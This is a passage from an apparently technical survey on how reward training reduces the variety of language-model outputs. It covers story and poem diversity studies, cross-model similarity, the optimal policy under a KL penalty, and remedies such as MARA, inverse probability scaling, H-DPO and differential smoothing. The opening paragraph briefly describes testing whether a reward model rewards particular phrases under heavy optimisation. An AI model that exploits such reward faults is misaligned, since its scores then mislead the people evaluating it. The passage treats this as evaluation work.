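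To check whether the reward favours particular wording, an evaluator can take the phrases that became more common, add each one to some outputs and delete it from others, and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The evaluator then scores both versions with the reward model and asks readers which they prefer. If a phrase raises the reward and readers dislike it, the reward has a fault. This can only test phrases that someone suspects. It may also miss phrases that are harmless in ordinary summaries and earn a high reward only in combination with others, in the strange text that heavy optimisation produces.

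Human preference for a model's text can rise and then fall during training, so testing only the final model may show an overall improvement but miss a recent decline. Repeating the blind reading at several checkpoints, with the same prompts and a fresh shuffle each time, shows whether the text was better earlier.

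## Stories: when each text is good and the set is too alike

A reader can spot a garbled summary without seeing any others. After reward training, a model's stories may have no such faults but still be too alike, which a reader can notice only by reading several. Most evaluations of fiction don't require anyone to read several in a row.

### What a rating of one story leaves out

An average rating doesn't measure how much a model's stories differ, because each story is scored on its own. A model that produced only its best-rated story would have the highest average rating it could get, with no variety. Win rates against another model have the same limitation, because a reader compares one story from each model and never two from the same model. Reward models also score one story at a time, so training on their scores never rewards variety.

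These five plots, invented for illustration, could each make a decent short story:

| Opening | What happens | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp had not gone out in forty years. | Elias, a lighthouse keeper, finds a letter from his late wife and forgives himself. | He teaches a village girl to light the lamp. |
| The clock had not stopped in thirty years. | Mara, a clockmaker, finds a note from her late father and forgives herself. | She teaches an orphan to wind the clock. |
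| The oven had not gone cold in twenty years. | Tomas, a baker, finds a recipe from his late brother and forgives himself. | He teaches a runaway to knead the dough. |
| The library had not closed in fifty years. | Elara, a librarian, finds a card from her late teacher and forgives herself. | She teaches a newcomer to mend the books. |
| The boat had not missed a tide in sixty years. | Jonas, a fisherman, finds a message from his late son and forgives himself. | He teaches his grandson to steer. |

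If five stories share a plot but have different settings, a reader who gives each one 8 out of 10 gives the set the same average as five unrelated stories of equal quality. The set has five modes if a mode is a setting, but only one if a mode is a plot.

Real models come close to this. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) sampled 20,000 stories from small current models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five variants of "Write a story". At least one word from a set of eleven appeared in 88.3% of the stories, a lighthouse in 51.2%, and a character called Elias in 26.5%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

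Hamilton and Mimno also searched the training data of Olmo 3, the one model in the group whose data is public. The eleven words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for preference tuning and 10.9% of those for reward training. This fits the idea that the later stages favoured such stories. But most of these stories (2,092 of about 3,000) were in the supervised data, Hamilton and Mimno tested no base model, and nobody retrained a model without the stories to see whether Elias disappeared.

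*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in plots. GPT-4 was given the beginning of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", in which a man who is late for his train asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's 100 continuations, the policeman tells him to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. In some others, the policeman walks with him. A person who read only one of these endings might find it charming, and couldn't know how often it recurs.

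### An ending chosen in advance

Some loss of range in stories is deliberate. Before chat models, language models that generated plots tended to wander, and Tambwekar and colleagues used a reward to address this in *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping* (2018). The user chose an ending, and the system earned rewards for moving towards it. The trained system reached the ending about 93% of the time. Readers in a study found the order of its events more plausible and were more likely to see its plots as a single coherent story.

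The chain rule separates the intended narrowing from possible side effects. If E is the ending of plot Y, then

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(E \mid x) + H(Y \mid E, x)$$

Training was supposed to bring the first term close to zero. If the original system had spread its plots evenly over 20 endings, this change alone would lower the entropy by ln 20, or about 3 nats. The second term measures the variety of routes to a given ending. Training was also meant to reduce this term somewhat by removing incoherent routes, but losing coherent ones would be a side effect. If every plot that ends in a wedding begins with a chance meeting and continues with a quarrel, training has fixed much more of the plot than the user asked for.

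The reported results don't show whether this happened. The 93% figure covers only endings, and readers judged plots one at a time. Tambwekar and colleagues also found that the generated stories were about as probable as those in the training corpus, but a system that repeated one typical plot could get the same result. A fair test would take coherent plots from the untrained system that happen to reach the chosen ending and compare their variety with that of an equal number of coherent plots from the trained system.

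Chat models differ in that nobody specified the ending. When a user types "Write a story" and half the replies contain a lighthouse, none of that narrowing comes from the request.

### Which stage narrows creative writing

Researchers who compare training stages agree that creative writing narrows, but they disagree about which stage causes it. In an early controlled comparison, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and reward training affect token-level variety differently from variety between whole outputs. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony's team attributed the loss of variety on creative tasks to the reward step.

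*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared five small base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 53 prompts from a Reddit forum for short fiction. For each prompt, there were 50 human stories for reference, and each model wrote 50 more. To keep the base models on task, the researchers included the first 20 tokens of a human story in every prompt. All the per-prompt diversity measures fell after tuning.

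They also measured two kinds of overlap with the human stories. *Precision* is the share of model stories that fall within the region of an embedding space occupied by human stories, and *recall* is the share of human stories that fall within the region occupied by model stories. After tuning, precision rose and recall fell. More of the model's stories resembled something a person had written, but together they covered less of what people write. In the two Olmo families, whose intermediate checkpoints are public, preference tuning had the largest effect.

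In contrast, Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety in Olmo 3's stories. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also attributes the loss of variety to supervised fine-tuning, because its examples are less varied than the pretraining data. The models, training data and measures all differed, so these results needn't conflict.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on a version of hide-and-seek in which predictable players lose more often. The model picks a hiding place, and an opponent who knows the model's probabilities searches the most likely one. A player who chose at random would win about 86% of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model won 75.5%. Versions of the same model won 53.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 34.9% after preference tuning and 33.2%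 after the final reinforcement learning stage, so the first two stages caused nearly all of the drop. Fiction has no opponent to exploit a predictable plot, so readers have to judge whether the lost randomness matters there.

West and Potts therefore also had crowd workers compare four-line poems by the base model and two aligned versions, which were trained to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. For each of four topics, workers compared pairs from a pool of 15 poems, five per model. In separate tasks, workers chose which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. The table shows how often each model wrote the winning poem.

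| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The winning base poem about coffee opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while an Instruct poem starts "In brewed aroma delight takes flight". Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, though with only four contests the −0.08 is indistinguishable from zero. If raters reward pleasantness and are indifferent to originality, a model trained on their choices will become more pleasant and will keep its originality only by chance. The poems are a small sample, and originality in one poem isn't the same as variety across many, since a model could write the same strange poem every time.

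### Flattening or editing

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how narrowing affects the text itself. They cut off published short stories partway through and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue them. They used a classifier to label the emotion in each sentence and measured style with embeddings designed to ignore content. The figures below are for about 3,000 stories from *The New Yorker*.

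| | Human authors | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that express conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences that express surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variance in style between stories, relative to humans | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |
| Distance from the human distribution of styles | – | 0.25 | 0.52 |

These figures could be read as good editing, because the base model writes melodrama in every style at once and training calms it down. Li and colleagues reject this reading, partly because they say the finished model ends up further from human emotion than the base model was, but their percentages don't support that. The finished model is about 12 points from the human figure for conflict, compared with 27 for the base model. It is also closer on surprise, and the two are equally far off on neutral sentences. Training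 also brought three other model families closer to the magazine's human writers on emotion. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 55% to 68% of the base models' sentences and 33% to 39% of the tuned models', compared with 41% for the writers.

The results for style are harder to explain as editing, because a good editor would not make literary and amateur fiction sound the same. Human stories from *The New Yorker* differ greatly in style from those on an amateur website or from a writing workshop, with a distance of up to 0.61 between collections. When the finished model continued the same stories, the distance between collections never exceeded 0.01.

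Variance relative to humans needs more care, because it compares one model with hundreds of authors. A single novelist's stories would also vary less than a magazine's. The magazine is too demanding a standard for one writer's assistant, but a reasonable one for a system that supplies drafts to thousands of people.

### The same answers from different models

A user who tires of one model's stories might try another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much that would help. The study took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, many of them for creative writing, and sampled 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models. It measured how similar the responses were by the cosine similarity between their embeddings.

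Within a model, the average similarity between responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page. Similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 61% of response pairs under a sampling method designed to increase variety, at a temperature of 2.

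Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request explains much of the reported similarity but not all of it. Neither team collected human responses to the same requests, so we don't know how much more alike the models' responses are than people's.

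Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the responses in two dimensions and saw two clusters, one for time as a river and one for time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses. The rest were spread over sculptors, pickpockets, fires, trains and many others, though much of that spread came from responses that offered several metaphors. Among responses that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. The responses were therefore concentrated, at least for this topic, though the two-cluster description was wrong. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

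Jiang and colleagues didn't compare base and trained models either, so their results can't show that reward training caused the sameness, but they do offer a clue about how it could. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models' scores agreed less well with the average human rating among responses of similar quality. Removing the best and worst responses lowers almost any correlation, which explains part of the drop. Still, the finding is consistent with the earlier example of a reward model that scored "42" above "6" when either number was acceptable.

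### What word counts and embeddings miss

The five invented stories show why common measures can fail on fiction. Their names, jobs and settings all differ, so a measure based on shared words would rate the set as varied. An embedding of a whole story mostly reflects its topic, so it might place the keeper's story far from the baker's, which has the same plot, and close to one in which Elias wrecks a ship for the insurance money.

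*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests two features of stories that these measures can miss: how the emotions rise and fall, and what type of opening the story has. Both became less varied even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper suggests that training amplifies implicit preferences in the feedback. If raters slightly favour a quiet opening and a hopeful ending, a model can learn to use both every time while its vocabulary stays varied. The paper calls this diagnosis preliminary, and its abstract gives no figures, so it is better evidence that these measures can miss a loss of diversity than of how large that loss is.

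Xu and colleagues measure recurring plot points directly. They divide a story into segments, cut it off after segment j, and have a model write K new continuations. GPT-4 then judges whether each continuation contains something like segment i of the original. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share that do, the uniqueness of segment i is

$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j<i} \lambda^j \ln p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j<i} \lambda^j}$$

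with λ below 1, so that a plot point counts as less unique if it recurs when the model has seen only the first few segments. A plot point that appears in half of the continuations contributes 0.69, and one that appears in 1 of 100 contributes 4.6. Across 100 stories, plot points from GPT-4 and Llama 3 recurred often, while those from human stories rarely did. The scores also correlated moderately with how surprising people found each segment.

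That comparison favours the human writers, because the new continuations always come from a language model. A high score for a human story means the model wouldn't have written it, but gives little evidence about whether other people would have. Comparing the range of human and model writing would require several people to finish the same story.

An evaluator can label each story in a sample by its type of opening, emotional arc, central conflict and ending, then compute the effective number for each feature before and after training. If 20 stories from the reference model have an effective 8 endings and 20 from the trained model have 2, the range of endings has narrowed, whatever the embeddings show. The evaluator needs to check the labels by hand, since people disagree about which differences between stories matter. The evaluator also needs to check combinations of features, because a model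 might use five openings and five endings but always pair them the same way.

### One reader, many readers

There is a good case that the narrowing is acceptable. In the comparison by Karouzos and colleagues, a judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's almost every time. The people who compared West and Potts's poems also gave the base model's poems the lowest median rank for preference. Much of the variety that training removes is worthless. Peeperkorn and colleagues had to supply the start of each story because their base models often produced repetitive text or something that wasn't a story. A person who wants one bedtime story for a child also loses nothing if the model would tell other families the same one.

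The last point is correct for someone who asks once. The evidence on preference is weaker than it looks, because readers chose between polished, similar stories and rough, varied ones. Choosing the polished stories doesn't show that they want the stories to be similar. Testing that would require offering them equally polished stories with more variety. Shypula and colleagues tried to combine quality and variety in one score, but the results for stories were mixed, so they don't settle the question.

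A model that varies its plots can satisfy more readers over repeated requests, even if it satisfies fewer on the first. Suppose 60% of readers like only plot A, 20% only plot B and 20% only plot C. A model that always writes A satisfies 60% of readers on the first request and the same 60% after ten. A model that picks among the three plots at random satisfies 33% on the first request, 70% at least once within three and 98% within ten. The same trade-off exists between pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics, where a checker takes the place of the reader's taste. A reward equal to average approval would favour the model that always writes A. Even readers who like A may tire of it, as Xu and colleagues suggest: an idea that seems inventive in one output looks mechanical after ten more.

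When many people use a model, its lack of variety may hurt someone other than the user. Each person who submits a lighthouse story to a magazine may be pleased with it, while the editor receives hundreds of them. Hamilton and Mimno's counts are the most relevant evidence here, because their short prompts resemble what a casual user might type. People who give detailed instructions will probably get more varied stories, though Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that spreading users over several models would help less than one might hope.

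People who write with a model add ideas of their own, but this does not always restore the variety. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote with GPT-3, a base model, with the feedback-trained InstructGPT, or without help. Essays by different people became more alike only in the InstructGPT group. The participants' own text stayed as varied as before, so the loss came from what the model contributed.

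This is the best evidence that feedback training can narrow what a group of people produces, because it includes a base model as a control. But it can't separate the effects of the reward step from those of the supervised step, and it covers essays rather than stories. For stories, Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance made individual stories better but the collection less diverse. That closely matches the worry about fiction, but as Li and colleagues describe it, the experiment compares writing with and without AI help, so it doesn't show how much of the similarity came from reward training and how much from many people sharing one source of ideas.

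## Changing the reward, the penalty or the sampling to keep wanted variety

When reward training has removed variety that users need, a developer can change the reward, the penalty or how users sample from the model. Which change helps depends on what caused the narrowing. The reward and penalty together may make a narrow policy optimal, so even perfect training would produce it. Or the optimal policy may be varied, and training narrowed the model more than the objective required.

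### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the maximum, define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1:

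$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into J gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this known result to work out how much variety the best policy has. For any two outputs, Z cancels:

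$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

In this example, a prompt has two good answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. It gives the remaining 0.6 to wrong answers. The table shows the ratio of the first good answer's probability to the second's under the best policy.

| Rewards of the two good answers | Ratio at β = 0.2 | Ratio at β = 0.05 |
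|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3:1 | 3:1 |
| First scores 0.2 more | 8:1 | 164:1 |
| Second scores 0.2 more | 1.1:1 | 1:18 |

When good answers earn equal rewards, the penalty's strength doesn't change their proportions relative to each other. If two good answers each earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the best policy at a penalty strength of β = 0.2 gives the good answers 74% and 25% and leaves 1% for errors. Entropy falls, but both good answers become about two and a half times as likely as before.

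When rewards are unequal, the outcome depends strongly on β. A gap of 0.2 between two answers could easily be noise in a learned reward model, as it would be between "42" and "6" as random numbers, yet at β = 0.05 it nearly eliminates the lower-scoring answer. If the rarer answer has the higher score, the two are equally likely at one value of β, here 0.2/ln 3, or about 0.18. GX-Chen and colleagues predicted that this crossover would occur at β = 0.132 for a simulated reward with two peaks, and the simulated policy did switch peaks between 0.15 and 0.10.

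Raising β limits the effect of a reward gap but also keeps more errors. In the example with equal rewards of 1, wrong answers have 1% of the probability at β = 0.2 and 17% at β = 0.5. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiments, a stronger penalty lowered both quality and the variety of summaries for each post over the range they tested.

A KL penalty keeps the probability of every answer the reference model can produce above zero, but that probability can be too small to preserve variety in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes from the nonzero probabilities that the penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that, at the commonly used β of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that were equally likely at first makes the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, so no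 user will ever sample the other.

### A lopsided starting point

Two good answers with equal rewards won't be equally likely under the best policy if the reference model favored one of them. Suppose the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.396 and 0.004. The best policy keeps this 99:1 ratio, so the second answer appears about once in a hundred samples, and a user who takes 16 samples has a 15% chance of seeing it.

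GX-Chen and colleagues count this as mode collapse by design, because they call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. It isn't collapse under Yu and colleagues' definition, because the effective number of good answers is 1.06 both before and after training, so retention is 100%. Users who need both answers are poorly served under either definition, but the variety was lost before reward training. In Olmo 3, for example, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety lost over the full training pipelines.

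The formula also applies to whole modes. If every wording of a proof earns the same reward, the proof's probability under the best policy is proportional to the sum of its wordings' reference probabilities. For tasks with a pass-or-fail checker, an evaluator can therefore sort the correct outputs into modes and compare their shares before and after training. If the shares are the same, any imbalance was there before training. If the common modes gained on the rare ones although all earned the same reward, the learning process narrowed the mix. With a learned reward, the evaluator also has to check whether the modes that gained have higher scores. Precise predictions are difficult when β is small because a few unusually high scores then dominate the calculation.

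### Narrowing that the learning process adds

Sinha and colleagues describe a feedback loop that adds to the narrowing, in which common answers gain probability relative to rare ones with the same reward. This narrowing comes from the path that learning takes. They attribute it to the objective of maximising expected reward, but any mix of two equally good answers earns the same expected reward, so that objective alone doesn't favour a narrow policy. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective and gives it a single best policy, which keeps both answers, although they say the narrowing occurs regardless of any KL penalty.

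Their equation can be solved for the earlier prime-number policy, which starts with probability 0.5 on 23, 0.3 on 29 and 0.2 on the wrong answer 27. The ratio of 23's probability to 29's rises from 1.7 at the start to 3.8 when accuracy reaches 99% and 9.5 when it reaches 99.9%. Training without a penalty therefore substantially reduces variety, but most of the loss comes after the model is nearly always right, so stopping earlier would avoid much of it.

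A second source is missed samples. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified case in which a correct answer earns a reward only if it is sampled. With eight samples, the answer with probability 0.3 has a 6% chance of being missed, and the answer with probability 0.1 has a 43% chance. At β = 0.2, missing the less likely answer reduces its final probability from 25% to 0.2%.

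Gai and colleagues identify another bias, in which each correct answer gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had. In the example, the first answer gains 0.44 and the second gains 0.15. Proportional gains leave their ratio at 3:1, so in this analysis only the missed samples narrow the mix of correct answers.

Random noise can narrow a policy too. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ideal update on a pass-or-fail reward leaves the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged, but real updates are noisy because they rely on a few samples. Suppose a policy splits evenly between two correct answers, and a noisy update moves it to 60:40, with either answer equally likely to gain. The average probability of each answer is still 0.5, but entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 in both cases. The next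 samples come from the new policy, so later updates don't tend to restore the even split.

Huang and colleagues prove that repeated noise lowers entropy on average, even if single updates sometimes raise it. Their proof requires entropy to be a concave function of the model's parameters along each update. For a choice between two options, this holds only while the likelier option's probability is below about 82%, so the theorem explains the early part of a collapse better than the end. They propose *conditional KL*, which penalizes changes in the mix of correct answers but leaves the policy freer to move away from wrong ones. This penalty targets the right quantity, but it can only preserve the existing mix, not make a lopsided one more even.

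GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output a random choice between 1 and 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Under ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number. Most chose 1, which the starting model already favoured. When rewards are equal, the objective preserves the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it can't explain why some runs settled on the less likely number. Noise and feedback during training must also have contributed to the collapse, though GX-Chen and colleagues mainly attribute it to the objective.

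### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives unlikely good outputs a larger reward. The developer sets a quality threshold τ, and the algorithm picks the good output z that is most probable under the reference model as an anchor. Outputs below the threshold keep their reward. Every output y at or above it receives

$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\,\big(\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

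In the example with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 1, the first answer is the anchor and keeps its reward. At β = 0.2, the second gets a reward of 1 + 0.2 × ln 3, or about 1.22. This bonus cancels the first answer's higher starting probability, so the best policy gives both answers the same probability. The method ignores any difference in quality above the threshold, which is useful if the differences are noise and harmful if they are real.

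In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format. The results on open-ended requests were weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a learned reward model, then scored its answers with a different reward model. The table compares two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, with MARA under the usual KL penalty and under a *forward* KL penalty, which swaps the policy and the reference model.

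| Model | Score from the other reward model | Embedding diversity | Distinct kinds of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA scored highest on the reward model it hadn't trained on, but its embedding diversity stayed well below the original model's and was no better than with ordinary training. The counts of distinct responses have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward version's gain is large enough to suggest a real increase.

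Sinha and colleagues propose *inverse probability scaling* (IPS), which divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome so that more common answers are no longer favored. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, 23 and 29, and six of eight samples give 23 while the other two give 29. Ordinary GRPO gives all eight the same reward, so they provide no learning signal. IPS estimates the probabilities as 0.75 and 0.25 and changes the rewards to 1.33 and 4. After subtracting the average reward of 2, each 23 has an advantage of −0.67 and each 29 has an advantage of 2, so the update makes the two answers' probabilities more equal.

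In the idealised case, each outcome ends up with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Under IPS, two correct answers with rewards of 1 and 0.8 would get probabilities of 56% and 44%, a much smaller gap than the exponential in the KL formula produces. But IPS can also preserve errors. If two right answers earn 1 each and twenty wrong ones earn 0.1 each for good formatting, the wrong answers end up with half of the probability. IPS therefore suits rewards that give wrong answers zero.

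Sinha and colleagues tested IPS on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning puzzles with several valid solutions each, such as finding all the block structures that match a view from above. They measured the share of valid solutions that appeared among the trained model's samples. This share was 44% with IPS and 16% with GRPO for causal graphs, 90% and 32% for block structures, and 61% and 10% for logical programs. Without a figure for the model before training, we can't tell whether IPS preserved variety or added it.

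The 44% came from the best of 15 combinations of two settings: the number of samples per prompt and a floor on the estimated probabilities. The other combinations scored between 18% and 42%. With four samples per prompt, the score was 18%, hardly better than GRPO.

IPS also requires a way to tell when two outputs are the same. That is easy for a number or a graph, but two long stories are never identical. If every story in a group counts as a separate outcome, each has the same estimated probability and the scaling changes nothing. A developer would first have to sort the stories by plot, and people often disagree about how to do that. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that probability estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes, and that the method doesn't work directly with algorithms that learn a separate value estimate.

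Both teams also trained models that generate drug-like molecules. Sinha and colleagues report that on one task IPS found 1,478 good molecules, while the standard method, REINVENT, found only one. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment on a task with the same name and reward, REINVENT found 5,433 and MARA found 5,635, a difference within the variation between runs. The setups evidently differ, and Sinha and colleagues' baseline was unusually weak, so their result probably exaggerates how much IPS would improve a well-tuned system.

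### Sharpening on purpose

Sometimes a model is too varied for its task. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, modify DPO so that a developer can choose how sharp the policy becomes. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy between policy and reference minus the policy's own entropy. Their method, H-DPO, multiplies the entropy by a factor α, which changes the best policy to

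$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/\alpha}\, e^{R(y)/(\alpha\beta)}$$

At α = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and its KL penalty keeps two equally good answers at their starting ratio, say 3:1. At α = 0.8 that ratio rises to 3.9:1, and at α = 1.2 it falls to 2.5:1. Values below 1 therefore make the more common answer more dominant even when the rewards are equal.

Omura and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with several values of α. Reducing α from 1 to 0.9 lowered entropy from 1.32 to 1.11 and slightly raised the average score on all four benchmarks. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) rose from 26.4% to 28.8%, but the three runs at each setting varied by about two points, so the gain may be noise. The gains were clearer but smaller on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test (about half a point), and IFEval (about one point).

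The effect on repeated sampling depended on the task. On GSM8K, α values below 1 improved pass@k overall. On HumanEval, α = 1.1 did better than ordinary DPO with more than 100 samples. Omura and colleagues attribute this to programming tasks having many valid solutions, whereas a math problem has a single correct answer.

The H-DPO paper also suggests choosing α by training at α = 1 and then testing several sampling temperatures, which takes little compute. If a lower temperature improves the results, a smaller α probably will too. But if a lower temperature is all the task needs, retraining may not be worth the extra compute. The case for H-DPO is strongest when both the temperature and the number of samples matter. On GSM8K with many samples, a model trained at α = 0.8 did best at a temperature of 1, while the ordinary model usually did best at 0.5.

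### Adding entropy everywhere

A *uniform entropy bonus* rewards higher entropy regardless of which outputs it comes from. If this bonus, with weight τ, replaces the KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$. Equally good answers then become equally likely, whatever the reference model preferred, but the bonus also makes wrong answers more likely. With two right answers that earn 1 and a thousand wrong ones that earn 0, the policy splits evenly between the right answers at both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, but it is right 98% of the time at the first setting and 23% at the second.

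A bonus also does little to offset gaps in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues note that a small gap still produces an exponential difference in probability.

Gai and colleagues found that the benefit of a uniform bonus depends on how many correct solutions each problem has. They estimated this number for four tasks and compared it with the bonus's effect on pass@8:

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Effect of the bonus on pass@8 |
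|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The pattern is consistent with extra variety helping only when it can lead to another correct solution. But there are only four tasks, and they differ in other ways besides the number of solutions.

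An entropy bonus doesn't always lower accuracy in mathematics either. In *Policy Split*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued training Qwen3 models that already reasoned well. For the 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on mathematics, science and general knowledge was 74.3% both with and without the bonus, and token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.57 bits. The effect probably depends on the size of the bonus, the starting model and the number of samples.

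### Separate treatment of right and wrong answers

Gai and colleagues' own remedy, *differential smoothing*, adds entropy among correct outputs and removes it among incorrect ones. It adjusts the advantage A of each output:

$$A' = \begin{cases} A - \gamma_p \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ A + \gamma_n \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

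Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the samples, and $\gamma_p$ and $\gamma_n$ set the strength of the two adjustments. The logarithm of a probability becomes more negative as the probability falls, so an unlikely correct output gets a large bonus and an unlikely error gets a large extra penalty.

In the theoretical version, which uses the reference model's probabilities, the bonus for correct outputs closely resembles MARA. If $\gamma_p$ equals β, the best policy makes all correct answers equally likely. If $\gamma_p$ is half of β, a 3:1 ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers shrinks to 1.7:1, so a developer can choose a partial correction. Gai and colleagues also offer a proof that the method beats a uniform bonus on both correctness and diversity. The printed diversity inequality is reversed under their definition, presumably by mistake, so the experiments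 are more useful evidence.

On five mathematics benchmarks, differential smoothing raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO, and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. It also improved pass@k by about 4% on Countdown. Another comparison measured each method's gain over the model before training, at up to 8,192 samples per problem:

| Samples per problem | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
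| 16 | +7.5 | +7.4 |
| 128 | +10.3 | +9.8 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

Unlike GRPO, differential smoothing didn't eventually fall below the starting model. This is the best evidence here that a remedy can preserve coverage without lowering accuracy on one attempt. But the claim that it consistently improves on GRPO at every k doesn't match the table, where GRPO was slightly ahead at 16 and 128 samples.

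The method depends on how much the checker verifies. If it verifies only the final answer, a strange chain of reasoning that reaches that answer by luck gets a larger bonus than an ordinary valid proof. The formula as written also uses the probability of the whole output, which is usually lower for long outputs, so it may favour long correct solutions. It doesn't distinguish rare wording from a rare strategy, so an evaluator should sort the valid solutions by strategy rather than rely on pass@k alone.

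### Two modes in one model

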